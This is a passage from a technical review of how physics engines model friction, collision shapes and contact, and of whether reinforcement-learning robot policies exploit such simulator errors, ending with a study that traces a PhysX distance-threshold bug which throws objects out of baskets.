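Engines usually store a friction coefficient for each surface, although friction is a property of a pair of materials. Different engines use different rules to combine the two values. The table uses a rubber-like fingertip with a coefficient of 0.8 and a slippery plate with a coefficient of 0.2.

| Engine | Default rule | Combined coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Larger value | 0.80 |
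| PhysX | Average | 0.50 |
| Drake | Twice the product divided by the sum | 0.32 |
| Bullet | Product | 0.16 |

The same two surfaces have five times as much friction in MuJoCo as in Bullet. Copying the coefficients from one engine to another therefore changes the task, even if both engines solve their contact equations perfectly.

MuJoCo normally uses the larger of two touching shapes' friction coefficients. If the designer of a walking robot's training environment lowers the floor's coefficient to 0.3 but leaves the feet at the default of 1, the combined coefficient is still 1. The robot appears to have learned to walk on a slippery floor, but the floor was never slippery during training. To prevent this, the designer can lower both values, give the floor a higher priority so that its value applies, or set the coefficient for that pair of shapes directly.

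A policy that walks well for this reason benefits from the wrong friction coefficient. It is hardly a contact exploit, though, because a coefficient of 1 is physically possible and the policy does what a robot on rubber matting should do.

### Friction forces that cancel out

A solver can divide friction among a box's four corners in many ways. Friction at the two left corners could push the box to the right while friction at the two right corners pushes it equally hard to the left. These forces cancel, so the box stays still, but they squeeze it. Le Lidec and colleagues call them jamming internal forces.

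In a test where a cube was pulled in one direction, solvers that work through the contacts one at a time also produced friction at right angles to the pull while the cube was at rest. Once the cube began to slide, the exact contact laws removed these sideways forces, because they require friction to oppose the motion. RaiSim's model drops that requirement, so the forces persisted. Solvers that treated all the contacts together appeared to avoid them.

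Adding compliance also removed the jamming forces from a standing quadruped. The softness that makes a held object creep therefore has a benefit.

The forces cancel, so they don't affect how the cube moves, and a policy rewarded only for motion can't gain from them. They matter when a policy receives contact forces as an input or loses reward for pressing too hard, as in some of the assembly studies. Such a policy could lose reward for a force that no real sensor would measure, or learn to rely on a reading that depends on the solver.

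Grasps should be especially prone to this, because several fingertips pressing on one object leave the same kind of freedom. Le Lidec and colleagues did not demonstrate this for grasps. They simulated a ball dropping into a robot hand, but used that scene to compare computing times.

### The walker that slid on hooked legs

The best-known story of a policy exploiting friction is about a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid. Krakovna and colleagues credit the clip to *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet. The clip shows a humanoid made of blocks folding its legs into a W shape and sliding across the screen on its side.

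On a level floor, low friction lets a robot coast further after a push, but it can't by itself keep the robot sliding. Only the floor can push the robot forwards, and friction opposes sliding at every contact point. If all of the robot's contact points slide forwards, the robot must therefore slow down.

To keep going, the robot needs at least one contact that pushes backwards against the floor. Small vibrating toys do this on real tables with slanted bristles, which grip while they press down and slip forwards when they lift. If the engine kept pushing two hooked legs apart, they could shake in the same way and move the robot even if friction were simulated correctly. The error would be in the energy from the overlapping legs. A fault that made the forces between the two legs unequal could also push the robot along, even without friction from the floor.

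A few measurements would separate these explanations:

- Someone could compare the robot's forward acceleration with the total friction from the floor divided by the robot's mass. A mismatch would mean that the forces on the legs don't balance.
- If the slide stopped when the legs could pass through each other, the contact between them would be the cause.
- If the slide continued, a run with higher floor friction would show whether the floor matters.

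Krakovna and colleagues do not name the engine, give the friction coefficient, or compare the reward with and without the fault. It is reasonable to believe the robot earned reward by sliding, but there is no evidence that it gained from an error in friction.

### Pulling a drawer by its handle

A robot can open a drawer by pinching the handle, which relies on friction, or by hooking a finger behind it, which works even if the handle is slippery. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-IKEA* that robots learn to pinch when trained in inaccurate simulators. The team built 1,079 simulated pieces of furniture from 83 real IKEA handles and knobs, with detailed collision shapes and adjustable resistance in the joints.

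The experiment compared three ways of opening drawers: a scripted pinch and pull, grasps chosen by a learned model called GraspGen, and control of the gripper by a human operator. The table gives the success rates for handles attached at both ends, which leave a gap for a finger.

| Method | Low resistance | Normal resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pull | 100% | 21% | 0% |
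| GraspGen | 96% | 32% | 11% |
| Human operator | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The human operators hooked a finger through the handle. On knobs, which offer less to hook onto, their success rate fell to 38% at high resistance, and both other methods failed every time.

These results suggest that the simulated friction was not too high. If the engine had given the gripper excess grip, the scripted pull should have worked on heavy drawers too, but it failed in the simulator for the same reason it would fail in a real kitchen.

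Xu and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. They report that the policy trained with simplified collision shapes learned to pull by friction, while the one trained with detailed shapes learned to thread a finger through the handle first. They explain, convincingly, that the simplified shapes filled in the gap behind the handle and left nowhere to put a finger. The paper gives no success rates for either policy, so how much their success differed is unknown.

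The policy that learned to pinch therefore missed a better strategy and gained no extra reward from the error. A real gripper can also pinch a handle, and pinching opens a light drawer in the accurate simulation, so the policy does not fit the definition of a contact exploit well. It is better described as overfitted to easy drawers and badly shaped handles.

#### A policy that relied on simple friction and worked

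Relying on approximate friction is not necessarily a problem. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, trained a policy to turn a tool to a chosen angle while a gripper held it loosely. The policy swung the arm to rotate the tool, and opened or closed the fingers to control how much friction slowed it down.

Antonova and Cruciani's simulator used a very simple model. While the tool turned, the friction torque was the sum of two terms, one proportional to the tool's speed and the other to the force applied by the fingers. The simulator estimated that force from the distance between the fingers, as if they were a spring. During training, they varied the friction by up to 10% and added delays to the robot's movements.

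On a real Baxter robot, the policy succeeded in about 93% of 30 trials with the modelled tool and about 83% of 30 trials with a tool of a different material. In simulation, it still reached the target 40% of the time when friction was changed by 250 to 500%. The policy received the tool's angle as input, so it could correct for friction that was stronger or weaker than expected.

They also trained policies in V-REP, a more detailed general-purpose simulator, but those policies failed completely on the robot. They attribute the failure to V-REP's unrealistic model of how the robot carries out commands. The two simulators differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friction. But it shows that a policy can depend heavily on a crude friction model and still learn something that holds in the real world.

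### Sliding feet on walking robots

Simulated legged robots often learn to shuffle or drag their feet. Designers commonly discourage this by subtracting reward when a foot moves along the ground while carrying weight, which is sensible because dragging wears out real feet and catches on obstacles. Dragging is not evidence of a contact exploit, because real feet can slide too, and a reward based only on forward speed does not encourage lifting them.

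Creep is more likely to slow a walker than to help it. When a foot pushes backwards on the floor, it creeps backwards, and the body loses that distance. If a foot carries 12 N of horizontal force and MuJoCo treats it like a free 1 kg body, the creep equation gives a slip speed of 6 to 13 mm/s, depending on how deeply the foot has sunk into the floor. Over a stance of 0.3 seconds, the robot loses 2 to 4 mm. If a policy learns to drag its feet in MuJoCo, creep is therefore probably not the cause.

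Le Lidec and colleagues tested how much the contact model matters for walking. They ran the same controller with different contact models on a simulated Solo-12, a small quadruped with twelve motors. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot followed its target speed about equally well with every model, because its feet mostly stuck to the ground and the models agree when feet don't slip.

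They then used bumpy ground, with a roughness of about 10 cm, and lowered the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robot's speed under both the convex model and RaiSim's soon deviated clearly from its speed under the full nonlinear laws. The feet now slipped often, and the contact errors appeared at the slipping feet.

The test introduced roughness and low friction together, so their separate effects are unknown. The reference solver, which used the full nonlinear laws, also sometimes reached its iteration limit on the rough ground and returned inaccurate forces. The differences in speed therefore show only how the simulations differ from one another, and nobody measured which was closest to a real Solo-12.

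The controller also used model predictive control instead of a learned policy. This method repeatedly plans a short way ahead with its own model of the robot and corrects the plan as the robot moves. It could not discover a flaw in the engine through millions of attempts. Reinforcement learning could make the differences larger by finding movements that work especially well in one contact model, or smaller if the policy learned to avoid slipping.

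A direct test would train a policy on the slippery ground in the convex model and then run it, without further training, under the full nonlinear laws. Its reward might fall simply because the contacts were unfamiliar, so it would help to train a second policy under the nonlinear laws and run it in the convex model for comparison. If only the first policy lost much of its reward, and the loss came from steps in which its feet slid, there would be good reason to think it had learned to use the convex model's error.

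## Collision shapes, margins and switched-off collisions

An engine computes contact forces only for the shapes it tests for collisions, and these are rarely the shapes on screen. A simulated mug usually has a detailed visual mesh, with a handle and a hollow inside, and a coarser collision mesh that the engine can test quickly. MuJoCo's viewer can show or hide groups of shapes, and URLab's *Geometry & Collision* describes a convention of keeping visual-only and collision-only meshes in separate groups. A video of a trained policy may therefore show none of the shapes that produced the forces.

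According to *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), simulators use the collision mesh in the asset file and generate one from the visual mesh only if the file has none. Generated meshes often fail to support the intended interaction, because the algorithm is based on an object's geometry and not on how the object will be used. The paper is about sabotage by asset suppliers, who can tamper with a collision mesh that few users look at, but a simplification made without malicious intent can affect training in the same way.

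### A cup with an invisible lid

The convex hull is the crudest common collision shape. It is the shape a tight rubber sheet would take around the object. It has no hollows, so standard algorithms such as GJK can process it directly. According to ROS's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries*, MuJoCo puts a convex hull around each imported model, and an object modelled as one piece loses the features a robot would use. For example, a plate loses its hole and a mug loses its inside, as the simplified IKEA handles lost the gap behind them.

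Suppose a cup is 80 mm wide and 100 mm tall, with walls and a base 3 mm thick. Its convex hull is a solid cylinder, but 83% of that volume is air in the real cup. The task is to slide the cup 50 mm across a table to within 10 mm of a mark. The policy controls a finger 16 mm wide and sends the fingertip to the middle of the mouth, 5 mm below the rim.

In the simulator, the fingertip stops on an invisible lid, 5 mm short of its commanded position. A controller with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m therefore presses on the lid with 10 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the finger can pull the cup sideways with up to 8 N. If the cup weighs 300 g and slides on the table with a coefficient of 0.2, the table resists with only 2.6 N, even with the finger pressing down. The cup follows the finger for the full 50 mm and the policy earns its reward.

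With a hollow cup, the same commands put the fingertip in open air, so the finger moves 29 mm before it touches the wall, pushes the cup for the remaining 21 mm, and leaves it 29 mm short of the mark. The behaviour would meet all three tests for a contact exploit, and replaying the commands with a hollow collision shape would reveal it. A policy that observes the cup's position might keep pushing to correct the shortfall, and its performance would then drop much less.

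Filling in the cup also takes a strategy away, because no gripper can pinch the wall of a solid cylinder.

Even an object without hollows can change shape when it is converted to a convex mesh. According to NVIDIA's *Geometry*, PhysX limits these meshes to 255 vertices and 255 faces, and designers can set lower limits to save time. When a hull reaches its limit, PhysX normally expands it until it encloses all the original points. If the limit turned a round peg with a radius of 8 mm into a 16-sided prism, the corners would stick out by 0.16 mm, a noticeable part of the 0.5 mm clearance in many assembly tasks.

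### Convex pieces and early contact

Convex decomposition keeps hollows by building the object from several convex pieces, but each piece still fills in its own concave curves. If eight equal pieces form the wall of the cup, the inner face of each becomes flat and extends up to 2.8 mm into the opening. A round object with a 35 mm radius would fit the real mouth, whose radius is 37 mm, but not the simulated one. Using sixteen pieces reduces the 2.8 mm to 0.7 mm.

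Splitting objects into more hulls makes collision checking slower. In Genesis' *Mesh processing* guide, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of hulls. When two decomposed objects meet, the engine may have to test every hull of one against every hull of the other, so doubling the hulls in both can quadruple the number of tests.

When a collision shape is built from convex pieces, the pieces may not meet exactly. A thin fingertip could enter a crack between them and get a grip that the real object does not offer. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) warns of a related problem: contacts between convex pieces can push in the wrong direction, so that parts snag on each other. A snag could help a policy that has to hold an object and hinder one that has to slide it.

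Collision margins change the effective size of a shape without changing its mesh. PhysX does this with two distances, the contact offset and the rest offset. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the contact offset sets how early the engine generates contact points. Its default is 2 cm per shape, so two bodies get contact points when they are still 4 cm apart. The contact force then builds up smoothly and reaches full strength only at the sum of the shapes' rest offsets, so the bodies don't bounce off each other at 4 cm.

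With a rest offset of 1 mm on each shape, a gripper holds a cup from 2 mm away. This gives the policy a slightly longer reach, but tight holes become too tight, as they did for the beams and the USB plug in the Midas tests. The contact offset matters more if the reward is carelessly designed. If the reward counts contact points instead of measuring force, the policy could earn reward by hovering a finger near an object. In Newton, the two distances are called margin, which moves the contact points, and gap, which changes how early they appear.

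### Floors made of triangles

Triangle meshes follow an object's surface closely, including its hollows, but a triangle has no thickness. A foot that gets past the surface between two collision checks may fall through because, unlike a solid floor, the mesh has no interior to push it back up, and many engines also ignore contacts from the back of a face.

The seams between triangles can also cause false collisions. A foot sliding on a flat floor usually overlaps it slightly. When the foot reaches the next triangle, the engine may treat that triangle's edge as a tiny wall and push the foot backwards or upwards. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Bounce from joint of 2 triangleMeshes*, one user reports bodies bouncing where two meshes join, which they fixed by ignoring contacts close to triangle edges. Another user describes a simulated arm that often received "a huge shock" when it hit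 a manikin's body. Replacing the body's mesh with a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, stopped the shocks.

NVIDIA recommends a positive rest offset for this kind of problem, because bodies slide more smoothly when they rest slightly apart than when they overlap. The offset leaves a small air gap under every foot.

A seam that catches a foot gives it more grip than friction allows, and one that bounces it upward adds height without effort. A policy could exploit either effect if the seams were in the same places in every episode and its observations revealed its position. On terrain that changes between episodes, seams are closer to random noise. No documented policy has learned to use them.

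### Signed distance fields in Factory

Threaded parts are the hardest to model with any of these shapes, because only thin, curved ridges hold a nut on a bolt. Narang and colleagues tried four representations of an M4 bolt, which is 4 mm across.

| Representation | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1 shape | Threads disappear |
| Convex decomposition | 951 hulls | Inaccurate and unstable contact with the nut |
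| Triangle mesh | 47,000 triangles | Stable only with steps of 0.1 ms, at 1/80 of real time |
| Signed distance field | 5.3 million samples | Accurate, stable and fast |

A signed distance field, or SDF, is a function φ that gives the distance from any point x to the nearest surface, with a negative sign inside the object. Its gradient ∇φ gives the direction in which φ rises fastest, which inside the object is straight towards the nearest surface. A point inside the object can therefore get out by moving

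−φ(x) ∇φ(x)

If φ is −0.2 mm, the point has to move 0.2 mm along the gradient. φ is positive in the cavity of a cup, so the cavity stays empty.

Factory extends PhysX and works in four steps:

1. Before the simulation starts, it samples φ on a three-dimensional grid around one part and stores the values in graphics memory.
2. At each time step, it takes every triangle of the other part and searches for the point on it that is closest to, or deepest inside, the first part. Each triangle supplies one candidate contact. An M4 nut and bolt produce about 16,000 candidates in less than a millisecond.
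3. It groups candidates that push in similar directions into patches, starting each new patch from the deepest contact left over, and keeps only a few contacts per patch.
4. A Gauss-Seidel solver computes the forces.

The third step reduces the 16,000 contacts to about 300. This works because a few well-placed forces can produce the same total force and torque as thousands of small ones. Each contact and its constraints take up about 160 bytes, so 1,024 nut-and-bolt pairs would need 2.6 GB without the reduction and about 50 MB with it. Factory could then simulate 1,024 pairs in real time on one graphics processor. According to Narang and colleagues, the previous best for a general-purpose simulator was a single pair at 1/20 of real time.

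Factory's contact reduction discards some contacts and caps the number of patches for each pair of shapes at a value between 128 and 256. A policy would have difficulty exploiting this cap because the algorithm favours deep contacts. If discarding a contact lets a corner sink into the other shape, the corner's contact becomes deeper and is more likely to be kept in the next selection.

Many GPU engines have a cruder limit, a fixed amount of memory for all the contacts in a simulation. When it runs out, the engine can lose contacts regardless of their importance. If this happened while a policy was pushing into a heap of objects, some surfaces might stop resisting. There is no published case of this either.

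#### What Factory's policies learned

Narang and colleagues trained three policies in Isaac Gym for a simulated arm. The first picked up a nut in 100% of attempts, the second placed it on the bolt in 98.4%, and the third screwed it down in 85.6%. When run in sequence, the policies succeeded in 74.2% of attempts.

The paper remarks that reinforcement learning agents commonly "reveal and exploit any inaccuracies or instabilities" in a simulator, and treats successful training as evidence that the simulator is robust. The remark is based on developers' experience, and the paper gives no measurements to support it. Successful training is also weak evidence, because a policy can succeed as a result of a simulator error. The success check for screwing tested only whether the nut was less than one thread from the bottom, so a nut that had slipped through the threads would have passed. The forces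 are better evidence, because they were in the middle of the range recorded from people tightening nuts with a wrench. The paper doesn't report how deeply the threads overlapped while the policy ran.

Factory's method generated only one contact per triangle, so large flat faces with few triangles could sink into other objects. It also handled thin-walled objects, such as bottles, poorly.

Users also have to request an SDF for each object. If two colliding objects both lack one, Isaac Gym falls back to convex shapes. In Factory's scene of a robot taking nuts from a feeder, the nuts collide with one another as convex shapes, and the detailed threads matter only for contact between nut and bolt.

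An accurate method cannot correct errors in the models of the parts. The public models, from a standard assembly benchmark, included a network plug and socket that overlapped when joined. Narang and colleagues therefore made 60 new models. Their collision meshes for the connectors simplified the outside but preserved the pins and holes.

### Links that pass through each other

Designers also switch off some collisions. Neighbouring links of a robot often overlap at the joint, and an engine that treated the overlap as contact would keep pushing them apart. Newton therefore ignores collisions between directly connected links by default, and lets users choose when loading the model whether the robot's other links can collide with each other.

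Speed is another reason to switch off collisions. A humanoid with 30 links has 435 pairs that might touch, and a training run with 4,096 copies has nearly 1.8 million. Abuelsamen cites a two-armed teleoperation system in which a self-collision term in the controller, rather than in the physics engine, raised the computing time from 0.74 to 7.85 ms.

Without these collisions, a walking robot can swing one thigh straight through the other instead of around it, and a hand can reach any finger position by the shortest path. In *Physically Plausible Full-Body Hand-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2023), the finger joints could pass through each other and the whole body could pass through the table while the policy learned to handle objects. An earlier training stage had finger collisions enabled so that the basic hand movements would not include self-penetration. This makes fingers less likely to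 pass through each other but cannot rule it out, and it does not stop an arm from reaching up through the table.

#### A gripper that intersected itself

*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) is a practitioner's account of self-intersection during training. The policy controlled an XArm Lite6 arm in MuJoCo and had to pick up a cube. Some runs crashed because the simulation produced infinite or undefined numbers, and recordings of the last 100 steps showed the robot intersecting itself. Frizza had earlier made the gripper's contacts very stiff to reduce overlap, and stiff contacts produce a very large force when the overlap is deep.

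Frizza ended the episode whenever the robot intersected itself, which stopped the policy from learning to do so and reduced the crashes. Some crashes continued because the gripper squeezed the cube against the robot's base and the cube shot out at high speed. These crashes became very rare after Frizza returned the contact settings to their defaults.

The fingers originally overlapped the cube partly because of their collision shape. With identical contact and friction settings, fingers made from an imported mesh sank far into the cube, while fingers made from simple boxes gripped it much better. MuJoCo may have found fewer contact points for the mesh, so that each carried more of the load. Frizza saw the bad grip even when moving the arm by hand, so the policy did not cause it.

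This is a blog post about one project, and it does not show that self-intersection earned any reward. The arm hovered near the cube without lifting it both before and after the change, and it learned the task only when Frizza also made the motors less stiff. The intersections may have been accidents of a policy that was still moving almost at random. They meet the definition of a contact artifact, but there is too little evidence to call them an exploit.

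#### A humanoid trained with a simplified body

Getting up from the floor involves arms, knees and back, so the shape of the whole body matters. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in Isaac Gym at 1,000 physics steps a second. Their method, HumanUP, first finds a motion using simplified collision shapes, then refines it using the manufacturer's full shapes. For comparison, they trained a policy with the simplified shapes in both stages.

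| Training shapes | Success in simulation with full shapes | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified throughout | 94.0% | 0 of 5, on flat ground |
| Full in the second stage | 95.3% | 78.3%, across six terrains |

He and colleagues believe the policy trained with simplified collision shapes failed on the real robot because the contacts differed from the ones it expected. Yet it did almost as well as the other policy when they gave the simulated robot its full shapes. This is close to the test for a contact exploit that removes the suspected flaw and checks whether the reward drops. The reward stayed high, so the policy's success in simulation did not depend on exploiting the simplified shapes.

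Five failures in a row are very unlikely to be bad luck if the true success rate is close to 78%, so the training shapes probably mattered. Perhaps the full simulated shapes still differed from the real robot in places where the robot put its weight under the policy trained on simplified shapes. That policy also moved the robot less smoothly and used about 14% more energy, which may have made it less able to cope with real motors. The paper is good evidence that training on simplified shapes can make a policy fail on a real robot, but it does not document a policy that gained an advantage from them.

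### Feet on the edge

Robots that train on steps and gaps often learn to put their feet on the very edge. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, found that their four-legged robot did this on difficult obstacles because it saved energy. They added a penalty for every foot that touched the ground within 5 cm of an edge. They do not name the physics engine they used.

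| Measure, averaged over four terrains | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edge contacts per time step | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Progress along the course (1 = complete) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The penalty barely changed how far the simulated robot got. On the real robot, the policy trained without the penalty sometimes missed the edge and fell, in tests with five trials for each obstacle and difficulty.

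*Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) reports the same habit in a two-legged robot, which "tends to exploit the edge" when leaping. The researchers placed invisible virtual obstacles on the terrain and subtracted reward when points on the body entered them, in proportion to depth and speed. Later work refines the idea:

- *Walking with Terrain Reconstruction* (2024) uses two bands, with the full penalty within 2.5 cm of an edge and half of it out to 5 cm.
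- *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) finds sharp edges from the angle between neighbouring faces of the terrain and penalises the part of the foot that enters a zone around them.
- *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) sends a grid of rays downwards from each foot and penalises the fraction that hit ground more than 10 cm below it.

None of this establishes a contact exploit, despite the word "exploit", because a real edge can also hold a foot. The simulated robot is more precise. Its motors put the foot where the policy intends, while a real motor may miss by a centimetre or two. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* gives this reason, describing the behaviour as sensitive to motor error.

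Terrain shape could still contribute. Simulators often store terrain as heights on a regular grid, which turns a vertical drop between two grid points into a steep slope one cell wide. That slope could support a foot beyond the real edge. *Walking with Terrain Reconstruction* marks slopes above a threshold as vertical edges when it converts the grid to triangles. A researcher could test whether a policy depends on the extra ground by running the policy again on a much finer grid, where the slope almost disappears, and counting how many of the edge steps still hold.

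## Tracing an artifact to one setting in the engine

In the cases so far, researchers rarely identified the engine setting responsible and never reran the same episode with only that setting changed. Zhou and colleagues reran episodes this way using SimuGuard, a tool they attached to five robot benchmarks. Their most complete results come from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX through the SAPIEN simulator. There they mainly tested LingBot-VA, which predicts future video together with the robot's actions, and HyVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions.

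### Recording, detecting and replaying

SimuGuard wraps the function that advances the physics by one step, which covers 4 ms in RoboTwin. Before each step, it stores the commands to the robot's joints. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every body and the depth and strength of every contact. Video can miss what happened because the engine can throw an object within a single step, between two camera frames. Recording did not disturb the simulation in a check on RoboTwin, where all 59 tracked bodies followed identical paths with SimuGuard on and off.

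The detector then searches the recording in three stages:

1. It finds objects that start moving suddenly at a contact. The object must have touched something in the last 40 ms, be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, which is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Within 240 ms it must also travel 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or collide violently with its container.
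2. It discards falls. An object that drops by a height h reaches √(2gh), so the detector keeps an event only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast.
3. It discards motion that the robot passes on through another object. If the robot shoves a basket with bread in it, the bread has to move at least 1.5 times as fast as the basket.

The second stage does most of the filtering. In a task where the robot drops bottles into a dustbin, the first stage flagged 20 events, all of them ordinary falls. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, the detector agreed with human raters on 39 without the second stage and 58 with it.

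SimuGuard replays an episode by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded joint commands from the first step. It can't start partway through, because PhysX can't fully restore its internal contact data and the restored run drifts from the original by millimetres or centimetres. Zhou and colleagues replayed 96 failed RoboTwin episodes from the start, 2.42 million steps in total, and every recorded number matched the original.

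Reproducing an episode exactly requires restoring details that are easy to overlook. RoboTwin's success checks read the gripper opening that the policy commanded, so a replay has to restore this value as well as the motion. Without it, only 7 of 12 replays gave the original outcome. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the replay also needs the solver's starting guess at certain steps. None of 33 episodes matched without it.

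A rerun replays a recording with one setting changed. Changing the setting from the first step was uninformative because it also altered outcomes that did not depend on an artifact. For example, limiting the push-out speed from the start turned even failures without artifacts into successes. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied the new setting starting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. Everything up to that moment is identical to the recording, so any later difference comes from the change.

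### The can in the basket

In one episode, LingBot-VA puts a 10 g can into a basket and lets go. The can is drifting at 0.2 m/s, with no part of the robot touching it, when its speed jumps to 22 m/s in one 4 ms step. This gives it 2.4 J of kinetic energy, enough to lift it 24 m. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

Across 99 such artifacts on this task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. The push-out formula gives a speed of 5.4 m/s for clearing that overlap in 4 ms, and the can's velocity actually changed by 4.36 m/s. The can that reached 22 m/s is an extreme case. Its reported overlap of 27.5 mm accounts for only 6.9 m/s, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the rest. The can consists of 22 convex pieces and the basket of 54, so several contacts may have squeezed the can from different directions, like an agent caught in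 a narrow gap between a ramp and a wall.

The two pieces did not overlap in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced. They were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step.

### A triangle mistaken for a line

PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces with the GJK algorithm. GJK subtracts points on one piece from points on the other and joins the results into a simple figure, such as a triangle. It keeps replacing corners of the figure to bring it closer to the origin, and the remaining distance to the origin is the distance between the pieces. A triangle whose corners lie almost in a line would cause numerical trouble, so PhysX drops it and continues with one of its edges. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, does this when

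|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two sides of the triangle in metres. The left-hand side is the square of twice the triangle's area. The test therefore rejects any triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm fails, although it is nothing like a line. The number 2⁻²³ is a standard measure of rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, but as a fixed limit on areas it is far too coarse for the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall.

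The false contact then arises in four steps:

1. PhysX rejects a good triangle and continues with an edge, so the search stops getting closer to the answer.
2. GJK gives up and returns two points that are not the closest ones. For the can above, it returned a distance of 26.95 mm between pieces 21.1 mm apart. This exit also skips a check that would have ignored the pair, because RoboTwin's settings create contacts only between pieces less than 20 mm apart.
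3. PhysX builds the contact from the faces on which the two points lie. One of these can be on the far side of its piece, facing away from the other object.
4. Measured from that face, the gap and the thickness of the piece add up to an overlap. A gap of 15 mm and a piece 6 mm thick would become an overlap of 21 mm.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed this outside the simulator by calling PhysX's contact code from a short program. They gave it the recorded positions of 20 false contacts, four from the can task and 16 from a task in which the robot stacks three bowls. Version 5.3.1 returned all 20. With its threshold changed to version 5.4.0's value of 2⁻⁴⁶, it returned none, while four real overlaps between bowls kept their depth. Version 5.4.0 also included one other change to the same routine. Zhou and colleagues tested that change alone on the four can contacts, and all four remained.

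NVIDIA's newer threshold rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². But SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 include their own copy of PhysX 5.3.1, which still has the fault.

### Why a false overlap throws the can

The threshold explains the overlap, but the bodies fly apart because of a second design choice. According to NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide*, bodies created in overlap may "explode" because PhysX tries to resolve the overlap in a single time step. The guide recommends limiting the speed at which PhysX pushes the bodies apart.

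Zhou and colleagues isolated the push-out by placing the can at rest, without a robot, in 300 positions in and around the basket. In nearly all of them, the can really did overlap the basket by at least 5 mm. In the table, a can counts as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm. RoboTwin normally runs the solver with 10 position iterations and 1 velocity iteration.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed | Median distance |
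|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, 32 position and 8 velocity iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, push-out limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, push-out limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

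Raising the solver's position and velocity iterations together made the throws faster. The position iterations are the more likely cause, because raising only those to 32 in a smaller test from a depth of 20 mm increased the speed from 4.20 to 11.92 m/s. NVIDIA suggests that extra velocity iterations may help, since they reduce the energy that the push-out adds.

Few cans were thrown in MuJoCo because its compliant contacts push overlapping objects apart over several steps. With a shorter time constant, eight times as many were thrown. Designers of assembly tasks face a dilemma because they shorten the time constant to keep pegs out of walls. Stiffer contact makes deep overlaps rarer, but it pushes objects apart more violently when deep overlaps do occur.

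In Bullet, the speed at which the can is pushed out depends heavily on the error reduction parameter. With the can 20 mm deep in the basket floor, Bullet's default contact pushed it out at 1.02 m/s, almost the same as MuJoCo's 1.05 m/s. When the researchers raised the parameter to 0.8, the speed rose to 10.22 m/s, more than twice what PhysX gave with RoboTwin's settings. The push-out formula predicts only about 4.4 m/s, even with the extra 2 mm of overlap from Bullet's collision margins. As with the fastest can, something besides a single removal of the overlap must have added speed.

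PhysX throws objects only when they overlap deeply. When the can overlapped the basket floor by up to 10 mm, it left the floor at just 0.04 m/s. The small overlaps in an ordinary grasp are therefore unlikely to launch anything, but a false overlap of 20 mm can.

Correcting the threshold doesn't prevent every violent push-out. In another test in PhysX, a heavy cube landed on a light one and overlapped it by 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s. The newer threshold made no difference because the cubes really did overlap.

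### Reruns and a repaired engine

LingBot-VA attempted the can task 90 times. An artifact occurred in 37 of the attempts, and 21 of those failed. The researchers reran all 37 with one setting switched on just before the throw.

| Setting changed | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Contact offset cut from 10 mm to 1 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |
| Push-out limit of 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
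| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The can's speed is better evidence than the success counts, which would be misleading on their own. Only the smaller contact offset and the push-out limit brought the speed close to normal. More solver iterations made the can faster, but still turned over half the failures into successes because the can happened to end up somewhere better. Zhou and colleagues also let LingBot-VA take over one second before the artifact, without changing the engine. It succeeded in 10 of the 21 cases, because the model samples its actions at random and often took a different path.

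Next they repaired the engine by changing the threshold in a copy of SAPIEN's library. The new threshold also affects ordinary contacts during the grasp, so the motion in a replay drifts from the recording long before the artifact. They therefore could not test the repair with matched replays and had the models make new attempts instead. The five container tasks in the table involve baskets or stacks of bowls.

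| Model and tasks | Released engine | Repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 (12 with an artifact) | 98 of 100 (none) |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 90 of 100 (10) | 94 of 100 (1) |
| HyVLA, further attempts at the same tasks | 179 of 200 (30) | 196 of 200 (none) |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

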